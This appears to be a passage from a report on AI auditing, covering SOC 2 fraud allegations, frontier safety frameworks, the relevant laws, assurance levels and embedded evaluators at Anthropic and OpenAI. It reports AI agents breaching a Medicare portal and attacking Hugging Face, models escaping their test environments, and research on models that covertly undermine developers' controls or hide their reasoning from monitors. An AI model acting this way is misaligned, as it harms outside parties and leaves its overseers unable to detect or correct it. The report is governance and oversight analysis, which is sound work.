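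According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports found through a leaked spreadsheet shared the same standard text, and all 259 Type II reports contained the same typo. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software and takes DeepDelver's side, so its account warrants some caution. Shared templates are also normal in auditing, though identical test results from unrelated companies would be much harder to explain.

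Delve replied that it only supplies software, and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the reports. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a statement that Infinity Compliance reproduced. It attributed the similarities to standard templates. The founders called the accusations "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). They apologised to customers for the inconvenience and offered free new audits.

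Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names three customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, that announced they were moving to rival platforms. A class action against Delve was filed in a federal court in California on April 21. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are true.

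The accounting profession checks auditors through peer review, in which one firm examines another's work. WeMoral reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' peer review body told reviewers to look for identical risk assessments and tests across different clients. But Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm can sell reports for some time before its first review.

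A bank can check for itself whether the audit firm has a licence and has passed a peer review, and whether the report describes the vendor's actual product. If the lending vendor's report describes tests on servers the vendor has never used, the bank can reject it without waiting for a court ruling.

### What OpenAI's certificates covered

OpenAI's recent incidents allow a rough test of whether certificates help when an AI system misbehaves. By October 16, 2026, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct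 effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI's compliance list of July 28, a few weeks after the breach, included a SOC 2 report and ISO certificates for security and privacy, which covered its enterprise products. If OpenAI was running the agent for its own research, these documents probably didn't cover it.

Even if the agent was part of an enterprise product, the certificates would have been of little use to the Australian government. They concern the safety of OpenAI's own systems and its customers' data, and OpenAI could have kept that data safe while its agent broke into somebody else's portal. Similarly, a contract that requires OpenAI to report breaches of a customer's data would not normally require it to warn an outsider.

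OpenAI lacked an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which would have been more relevant because the standard covers harm to society. But a company could hold that certificate and still run an agent that breaks into a portal, since auditors would not normally test the agent.

No certifier is publicly known to have suspended a certificate over these incidents, and no large customer is known to have cancelled a contract. Some may have done so privately, since certifiers and banks do not usually announce such decisions.

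The incidents can't show whether certified developers behave better than others. The public knows about these 19 cases because OpenAI published them. A certified competitor that published nothing would appear to have a perfect record, even if its agents had misbehaved 50 times. A fair comparison would require all developers to report the same kinds of incident and how much they used their agents.

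### When audits work

An audit is most likely to make a supplier safer when the people who depend on the result choose the auditor. Suppose 40 banks that use our lending vendor each put $10,000 into a fund. They draw an audit firm at random from a list they have approved and pay it the same fee whatever it finds. The firm has $400,000 to do the work, and the vendor can't replace it with a more lenient one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want standard terms that stop the developers of the most capable models from shopping for a favourable auditor.

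The banks also need someone to recheck the auditor's results. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depended on one another. A well-paid auditor with no supervision could simply keep the money, and rechecks would achieve less if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. For the lending assistant, a second team could rerun a random 20% of the test files. If the auditor had wrongly passed ten summaries, the team would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of rechecking at least one of them. It would have only a 20% chance of rechecking a single false pass, so sampling works best against auditors who cheat repeatedly.

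The auditor has to examine the product that customers receive, at a time the supplier can't prepare for. This is harder with AI because a vendor can change its model overnight, whereas an implant stays the same after it leaves the factory. Banks could treat the audit result as invalid after each model change until someone reruns the tests.

A bad result also needs to have consequences. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial, so plants had good reason to fear an honest report. In New York, the fine for a first violation is at most $500, though each day can count as a separate violation. Our banks could sign contracts that stop payment for the assistant if it makes serious mistakes in more than one in 100 summaries, and let them leave without a penalty if the vendor doesn't fix the problem within 30 days.

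All this requires something that two competent auditors would measure in the same way, such as the number of second mortgages missing from loan summaries or the soot from a Gujarat chimney. Without such a measure, auditors tend to check whether a company has followed its own procedures, so even an honest and independent auditor can approve a dangerous product.

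## How do enterprise vendors treat catastrophic risk?

An auditor can only hold a developer to procedures that the developer has. Procedures for catastrophic risks should be in a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks name specific dangers and set conditions for releasing a model, while Cohere's deliberately concentrates on ordinary business risks.

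### What a framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023. Twelve developers have since published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most did so after promising to at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

Suppose a developer fears that its next model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Its framework would define a danger threshold, such as the model giving real help to someone with basic training in biology. The developer would then test for this, perhaps by asking 100 volunteers to plan the work, half with the model and half with only the internet, and having experts grade the plans.

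If the group with the model did much better, the framework would require specific safeguards, such as a filter that blocks 99% of such requests and enough security to stop a criminal gang from stealing the weights. If testers kept getting past the filter, the developer would have to hold the model back until it fixed the problem, and if it could not protect the weights, it would have to stop training.

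*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal framework based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, want developers to begin by stating the most risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity. For example, a developer might accept a one in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. Outsiders could then ask whether a filter that is 99% effective is good enough, and they would notice if the developer later relaxed the limit.

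### Why Cohere leaves catastrophes out

Cohere published its framework in February 2025, and the first version was still the only one it offered in early December 2026. When it announced the framework, Cohere (2025) wrote, "We are not focused on speculative risks." The company limits its assurance to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

Cohere accepts that future risks deserve attention but considers the research on them immature. It says studies of whether models could carry out research on their own or help someone build a biological weapon often do not clearly explain how the harm would happen. It also criticizes research on biological risk for looking only at access to information, ignoring the later steps an attacker must complete, and not systematically comparing models with other sources such as the internet. A developer that bases a threshold on this research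 may be measuring the wrong thing.

Another reason is that Cohere considers malicious use unlikely inside companies, where employers set the rules. A loan officer at our bank would have trouble getting help with a pathogen from an assistant that only summarises applications, and the bank would have a log of the attempt.

Cohere also wants to give customers evidence they can use. A bank, for example, can read the results of a penetration test or check whether a model treats job applicants fairly. Too much caution can also hurt people, and Cohere gives the example of a model that refuses more often to summarise CVs that are not in English.

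These are good reasons for an enterprise vendor to spend most of its safety budget on security and accuracy, but weaker reasons to skip testing for more serious harms. The argument from context has also become much weaker since Cohere wrote it.

In May 2026, Cohere released Command A+, its most powerful language model, under an open licence that lets anyone download, use and modify it. The model can run on two Nvidia H100 chips, according to Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026), so a small group could rent the hardware for a few dollars an hour. The most compressed version was downloaded 86,408 times in a month, according to Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4* page. The number of users may be smaller, because one company's servers may download a model many times. People can use the model without working for a company, and Cohere cannot cut off someone who runs their own copy. Users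 can also train the model further to remove its refusals.

Neither that page nor Cohere's technical documentation for the model reports any tests for dangerous abilities. Cohere may have run some privately, but its framework does not require them.

### The rule for releasing a model

Under a rule it calls its "bright line", Cohere considers a model safe enough to launch when tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions". For example, if the previous model refused 95% of requests for malware and the new one refused 80%, Cohere would have to investigate and fix the problem before launch.

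This rule is sensible for catching things that break in an update, such as the lending assistant that began to omit second mortgages. It works badly for new dangers, because a model can gain a dangerous ability without getting worse at anything. Command A+ scored 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can complete difficult tasks by typing commands into a computer. An earlier Cohere model scored 3%. Under the rule, the higher score counts only as an improvement. Customers wanted that improvement, but the same skill also helps hackers, although 25% is far from expert level.

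Refusal tests can miss an increase in catastrophic risk. Suppose an old model and its replacement each refuse 95% of questions about making a pathogen. The old model's answers to the other 5% are useless, but the new model's answers would work. The new model still passes the test because its refusal rate is the same.

Small declines can also add up. If a refusal rate starts at 95% and each of ten releases lowers it to 98% of its previous value, it would fall to about 78% (0.95 × 0.98^10). Each decline could easily look like chance, since a drop from 95% to 93% on a 500-question test is not statistically significant.

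Cohere refers to earlier "versions" in the plural, so it may compare each model with several predecessors, which would limit this drift. A fixed minimum score would prevent it. The rule also works only if the first model was acceptable, because a model that merely matches a bad predecessor is also bad.

It also matters who applies the rule. Cohere's modelling team runs the final evaluation, and the chief executive has delegated the release decision to the chief scientist. Customers can run their own further tests. But a bank that let a scoring model's developers also validate it would struggle to show its examiners that the model had faced effective challenge.

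### Has evidence from 2026 answered Cohere's complaint?

Computer attacks and loss of control are largely no longer theoretical risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that risks which were hypothetical a year earlier have become "serious, documented concerns". Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms.

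None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, and they do not show how likely a catastrophe is. But they are known and observable, so they meet the standard Cohere set in 2025. By that standard, vendors that sell agents, including Cohere, should now test whether those agents break out of their limits.

The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Cohere's point about the internet was already too sweeping when Cohere made it, because OpenAI had published a trial in January 2024 with 100 participants, half of whom had only the internet while the others also had GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. But Cohere was right that such studies left out laboratory work, since the participants only answered questions in writing.

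A trial published in early 2026 by the research group Active Site filled part of that gap. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus, and both groups could use the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those without. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences, like the one in overall completion, could have been due to chance.

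Cohere can therefore no longer say that nobody has done a proper experiment, although the result gives some support to its scepticism. Relying on that result for long would be risky. The participants were novices using models from mid-2025, so the trial does not show how much a newer model would help a trained biologist. A developer that doubts the danger could run a short test on its own model and publish the result, which would persuade more people than a general criticism of the field.

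### SaferAI's comparison of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%. One criterion is whether the developer states how much risk it will accept. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

| Developer | Overall score | Strongest area | Weakest area |
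|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Governance (49%) | Analysing risks (21%) |
| OpenAI | 33% | Treating risks (38%) | Analysing risks (28%) |
| G42 | 24% | Governance (38%) | Identifying risks (17%) |
| Meta | 21% | Analysing risks (27%) | Governance (15%) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Treating risks (27%) | Governance (12%) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Treating risks (28%) | Identifying risks (7%) |
| Amazon | 18% | Treating risks (23%) | Identifying risks (11%) |
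| xAI | 16% | Identifying risks (22%) | Treating risks (5%) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Governance (23%) | Analysing risks (11%) |
| Magic | 11% | Analysing risks (14%) | Treating risks (8%) |
| Naver | 10% | Governance (18%) | Identifying and analysing risks (7% each) |
| Cohere | 8% | Treating risks (12%) | Analysing risks (5%) |

The median score was 18%. A developer that copied its competitors' best answer to each criterion would score 54%, so existing practices could close much of the shortfall. The weakest areas were similar across developers. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and almost none had a process for finding dangers they had not already listed. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

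The scores measure what developers promise in their frameworks, not what they do. xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised, while another developer may do careful work that it never describes. The researchers also didn't judge whether thresholds were set at the right level, so a developer could earn points for one that is far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

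Cohere scored 8% partly because it focuses on different risks from those the criteria cover. The criteria come from industries that guard against disasters, so Cohere earns little credit for its work on discriminatory output or insecure code. It scored highest on treating risks, which includes protecting models from theft. A hospital choosing a note-drafting tool would reasonably care more about Cohere's security controls than about thresholds for nuclear weapons risk.

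But Cohere signed the Seoul commitments and presents its framework as part of keeping them. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Cohere's framework sets no such thresholds, so it is fair to mark the company down for falling short of its own commitment.

### How other enterprise vendors compare

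The policies below are the versions that Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA published in 2025.

| Vendor | Policy | Dangers it covers | Response to high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Add safeguards and get senior approval; pause if these are not enough |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | The same weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Do not release without suitable safeguards |
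| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | The same weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Review riskier models more closely and restrict them |
| IBM | Not among the twelve SaferAI counted | – | – |
| Mistral | None published, according to SaferAI | – | – |

Microsoft first runs tests that take relatively little effort to see whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. It does a deeper assessment only if the model is, which saves work on weaker models. Amazon has published an account of how it applied its policy to Nova Premier, its most capable model at the time. In 2025, it tested the model on all three dangers and concluded that it was safe to release.

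NVIDIA considers what a model can do, how people will use it, and how independently it can act. This resembles Cohere's argument from context, but NVIDIA names biological weapons and cyberattacks as dangers to assess. It also gives away the weights of many of its models, so it has the same difficulty predicting who will use them.

Microsoft's and Amazon's policies apply to models they develop themselves. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock should read Anthropic's framework, because Amazon's thresholds did not govern Claude's development.

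IBM has an AI ethics board and company-wide rules for reviewing AI, but no thresholds for dangerous abilities. This matters less at present because IBM's language models are small. Mistral's lack of thresholds is harder to excuse. It promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and it recently raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

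### Which vendors the laws cover

Three sets of rules now require some developers to have a framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law, and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final text of New York's RAISE Act. Both laws measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
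|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for new models |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

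Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon, commits a serious crime without real human oversight, or evades control. A developer above both thresholds must publish a framework with its own danger thresholds, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. It must also summarise the results of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, the subject of the next section.

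A developer that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold does not need a framework. It must still publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and not mislead people about catastrophic risk.

The states let developers choose their own thresholds but can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises in those frameworks vague. New York asks for a description "in detail", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. That department also supervises banks, so it will oversee some AI developers as well as their customers. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

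In Europe, the Code's safety chapter covers developers of models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. The drafters assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The chapter applies to models, not the systems built on them (*Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025)), so the vendor of our lending assistant has no duties under the chapter unless it trains such a model itself.

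OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly exceed every threshold. Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and IBM have far more than $500 million in revenue, so whether the American laws apply to them depends on how much computing power they use to train their own models. Reselling another company's model does not count.

Outsiders can estimate training compute with a common rule of thumb, which is to multiply the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. For IBM's Granite 3 model, with 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, that gives 5.8 × 10^23 operations, about one-seventeenth of the European threshold and less than one-hundredth of the American one.

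Command A+ uses 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters for each token. To reach 10^25 operations, Cohere would have had to train it on about 67 trillion tokens, which seems unlikely. Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026) gives the amount of text only as a broad range, so outsiders can't calculate the total precisely. This estimate also leaves out the computation used in some forms of later training.

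Cohere is probably below the revenue threshold too, since the Chinese report puts its annual recurring revenue at $240 million. Cohere's *Secure and responsible AI for Europe* (July 2025) announced that the company intended to sign the EU Code and cited its framework as evidence of its commitment to safety. But if a future Cohere model passed the European threshold, the current framework would fall well short, because it does not assess most of the four risks.

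### Should a smaller vendor have the same duties?

California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and there is a good case for that. If a full framework, with its tests and specialist staff, cost $5 million a year, it would take about 2% of Cohere's revenue and a negligible share of Microsoft's. Weaker models are also less dangerous. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) places Command A+ level with Claude 4.5 Haiku on a general index of ability. Anthropic tested Haiku before releasing it in October 2025 and decided the model did not need the stricter safeguards applied to Anthropic's strongest models. Command A+ would therefore probably not be much help in making a biological weapon, although a general index is only indirect evidence of that.

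However, the same law recognises that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. A pathogen made with a model's help is just as deadly if that model is a year behind the best one. As training gets cheaper, a smaller vendor will eventually build a model with an ability that worried the leading developers earlier, and if it publishes the weights, it can't take them back.

Revenue is an especially poor guide to danger. At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100 chip, 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million, not counting staff and failed experiments. Cohere could afford that. It has agreed to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha in a reported $20 billion deal (Deutscher, 2026), and in October it announced a funding round with a target of 7 billion Canadian dollars (Cohere, 2026). Because money from investors is not revenue, Cohere could train a model as large as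 those the law was written for and still not have to publish thresholds for its dangers.

Basing the duties on what a model can do would make more sense. Every developer of a sizeable general-purpose model could run a short set of tests for biological and cyber abilities and publish the results. Microsoft's first stage roughly does this testing, but in private. Only developers whose models came close to a danger threshold would need the full framework. Those that planned to publish the weights should need a wider safety margin, because they can't add a better filter after release. A small vendor could use tests that others had designed, so it would not have to work out how to assess biological risk itself.

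California may change its rules. In November 2026, the state's experts recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature has not enacted these proposals. Taken literally, the first two could cover a start-up that only adds a loan form to someone else's model. Including such companies would cost a lot and reveal little about the model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide which companies to cover. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

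A shutdown order could stop a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not the copies of Command A+ that people have already downloaded. The developer of an open model therefore has to run the tests before release.

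## What would an audit for catastrophic risk require?

Developers that publish frontier safety frameworks usually judge for themselves whether they have followed them. To check, an outsider would need to see unreleased models, internal test results and records of decisions, which a bank's audit clause does not cover. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out how such an audit could work. Outside assessors have since begun similar work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but with much less access and authority than the proposal's most demanding audits would need.

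### What the auditors would examine

The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk. Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks and biological weapons. Unintended behaviour ranges from an agent that deletes important files to a model that resists human control. Information security covers the theft of models and data, and tampering with them. "Emergent social phenomena" covers harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only incidents that fell outside it involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause serious harm.

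The auditors would examine the whole company. A developer might sell a chatbot with good filters while its own staff use a stronger, unfiltered model that can edit the company's code. An audit of the chatbot could be correct and still miss this greater danger. It could also miss filters loosened after the audit, or model weights kept on a poorly guarded server. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates often have the same weakness.

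Auditors would therefore look at how the company makes decisions and uses its computing hardware, as well as at its models. Hardware matters because a large training run needs thousands of chips. If a developer has 100,000 chips and its declared projects account for 80,000, the auditors should ask how it is using the other 20,000.

The proposal is aimed at developers no more than a year behind the state of the art that keep their weights private. Only part of it would apply to Cohere's Command A+, which anyone can download. It also leaves out companies, like our lending vendor, that only build on other firms' models. But Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

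### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) measures how much confidence an audit gives. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The costs below are rough estimates from the proposal.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 |
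| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the models' inner workings; training logs; incident records; interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related internal messages; power to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
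| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Very little | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives hackers little help. At AAL-1, auditors would run their own tests for a few weeks and report whether they found anything alarming. At AAL-2, they would also repeat some of the developer's tests, read the records of the release decision and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers receive. At AAL-3, they would watch training runs as they happened, which would make it hard for the developer to hide a stronger version. An AAL-4 audit should detect a false report even if the developer had falsified its logs.

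Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced. They do not think anyone can carry out the top two levels yet. For AAL-3, auditors would need a reliable account of how a company had used its chips, with cryptographic evidence that each training run happened as described. For AAL-4, they would need hardware that can prove which software it ran, and ways to detect tampering with the hardware. Much of this technology is still experimental. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets outsiders test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

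AAL-3 also faces organisational obstacles, because it requires several accredited auditors whom the developer does not pay, and a body that can inspect their work. The proposal's most optimistic dates were early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, provided that large investments began soon.

### Four kinds of review compared

The table sets this kind of audit beside the reviews our bank already relies on.

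| | SOC 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | Bank's vendor review | Frontier audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose losses matter? | The vendor's customers | The vendor, individuals and society, as the vendor assesses them | The bank and its customers | Everyone, including strangers |
| What does the reviewer examine? | Security and related controls | AI policies, roles and records | The product, the contract and the vendor's documents | Models, hardware and decisions |
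| What access does the reviewer get? | Samples of internal records | Documents, interviews and samples of records | The finished product and what the vendor agrees to supply | Several versions of a model at AAL-1, almost everything at AAL-4 |
| Does the reviewer assume honesty? | Largely, but checks samples | Largely, but checks samples | Largely, but can test the product | Largely at AAL-1, less at AAL-2 and AAL-3, not at AAL-4 |
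| Who pays? | The vendor | The vendor | The bank | Developers or donors now; never the developer at AAL-3 |
| What does failure lead to? | Exceptions in the report, perhaps lost sales | Corrections, or loss of the certificate | Extra controls or another vendor | At present, public criticism |
| Approximate level | Below AAL-1 | Below AAL-1 | Below AAL-1 | AAL-1 to AAL-4 |

The last row is an informal estimate for the three commercial reviews, which Brundage and colleagues do not place on their scale. Even at AAL-1, testers look for dangerous abilities and can switch off a model's filters. The commercial reviews normally include neither. A SOC 2 audit may still be more careful than an AAL-1 audit. For example, a Type II auditor who checks when departing staff lost their access has better evidence on that point than an AAL-1 team would collect in three weeks.

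### Who is inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests could not have prevented incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, therefore wants embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators with ongoing access similar to an employee's.

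Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access in September 2026. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the non-profit METR had started work, and likened the arrangement to examiners who work full-time inside large banks. METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

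OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. The table draws on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish much of what staff say |
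| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later its monitoring systems | The first phase covers a single run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on models that only staff use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

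Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the access assessors have falls well short of that. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

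OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication, but its agreement with Apollo does not let it demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule about what Apollo learns in conversation may matter more. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

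Transluce's restriction on unreleased models is harder to defend, because those are the models outsiders know least about. Transluce will have access to at least one. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, so someone with authority will probably read them, but the public won't see them in full.

### OpenAI's safety cases

Some of this work is meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that AI companies produce them too, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI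 risk* (2026) that it has adopted safety cases and also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

A safety case helps an auditor by showing which claims support the conclusion. Apollo's assignment has the same form, with four claims to check: that training did not reward models for undermining OpenAI's controls, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

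These claims depend on one another. If a model can hide its reasoning, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety, and some attempts during internal use may have gone unnoticed. An auditor who finds the claim about detection weak should therefore have less confidence in the claims about tests and internal use, even without finding new misbehaviour. A checklist would not show this dependence, because the company could fail one item and still pass the other three.

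But the developer writes the safety case and can leave out a danger that is awkward for it. At AAL-2, auditors would verify most or all of the argument. Transluce will be able to read safety case documents during its six weeks, but its job is to assess OpenAI's tests, not the whole case.

### What the assessors have published

METR has published the most. It reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The developers approved which private information METR could disclose.

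In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It criticised the size and wording of a staff survey, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

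METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the test scores. Faster progress matters for catastrophic risk because it leaves less time to find a dangerous ability before the next model arrives.

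METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. The study's length and its interviews resemble AAL-2, but METR lacked unrestricted access and examined one question. The assessment therefore falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2, though this is an inference from the published criteria, not an official rating.

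The same study shows why it helps to have an outsider read the private documents. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but concludes that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

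As of early December, none of OpenAI's four assessors appears to have published results from its embedded work, which has barely begun. Apollo has published earlier assessments of OpenAI's models, including one of GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

### What auditors can borrow

Frontier auditors can learn a lot from banks and accountants. METR's May review is a good example of the effective challenge that bank regulators describe in SR 26-2. The reviewers had the expertise to find faults in Anthropic's argument and were willing to publish them, and METR expected Anthropic to revise its report in response. But unlike a bank's validators, who can block a product, METR had no power to delay a model.

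Methods for auditing security controls carry over well. An accountant who checks that former employees can't open customers' files can use much the same method to check who can copy a model's weights. An auditor assessing catastrophic risk also has to include research and training systems, which the SOC 2 report given to customers may leave out, and assume more capable attackers.

Auditors can also borrow the practice of tracing records. They might draw 50 alerts at random from a developer's monitoring system and check how many reached the official incident list. If staff dismissed ten serious alerts without a written reason, the list is unreliable, and a low count doesn't show that incidents were rare.

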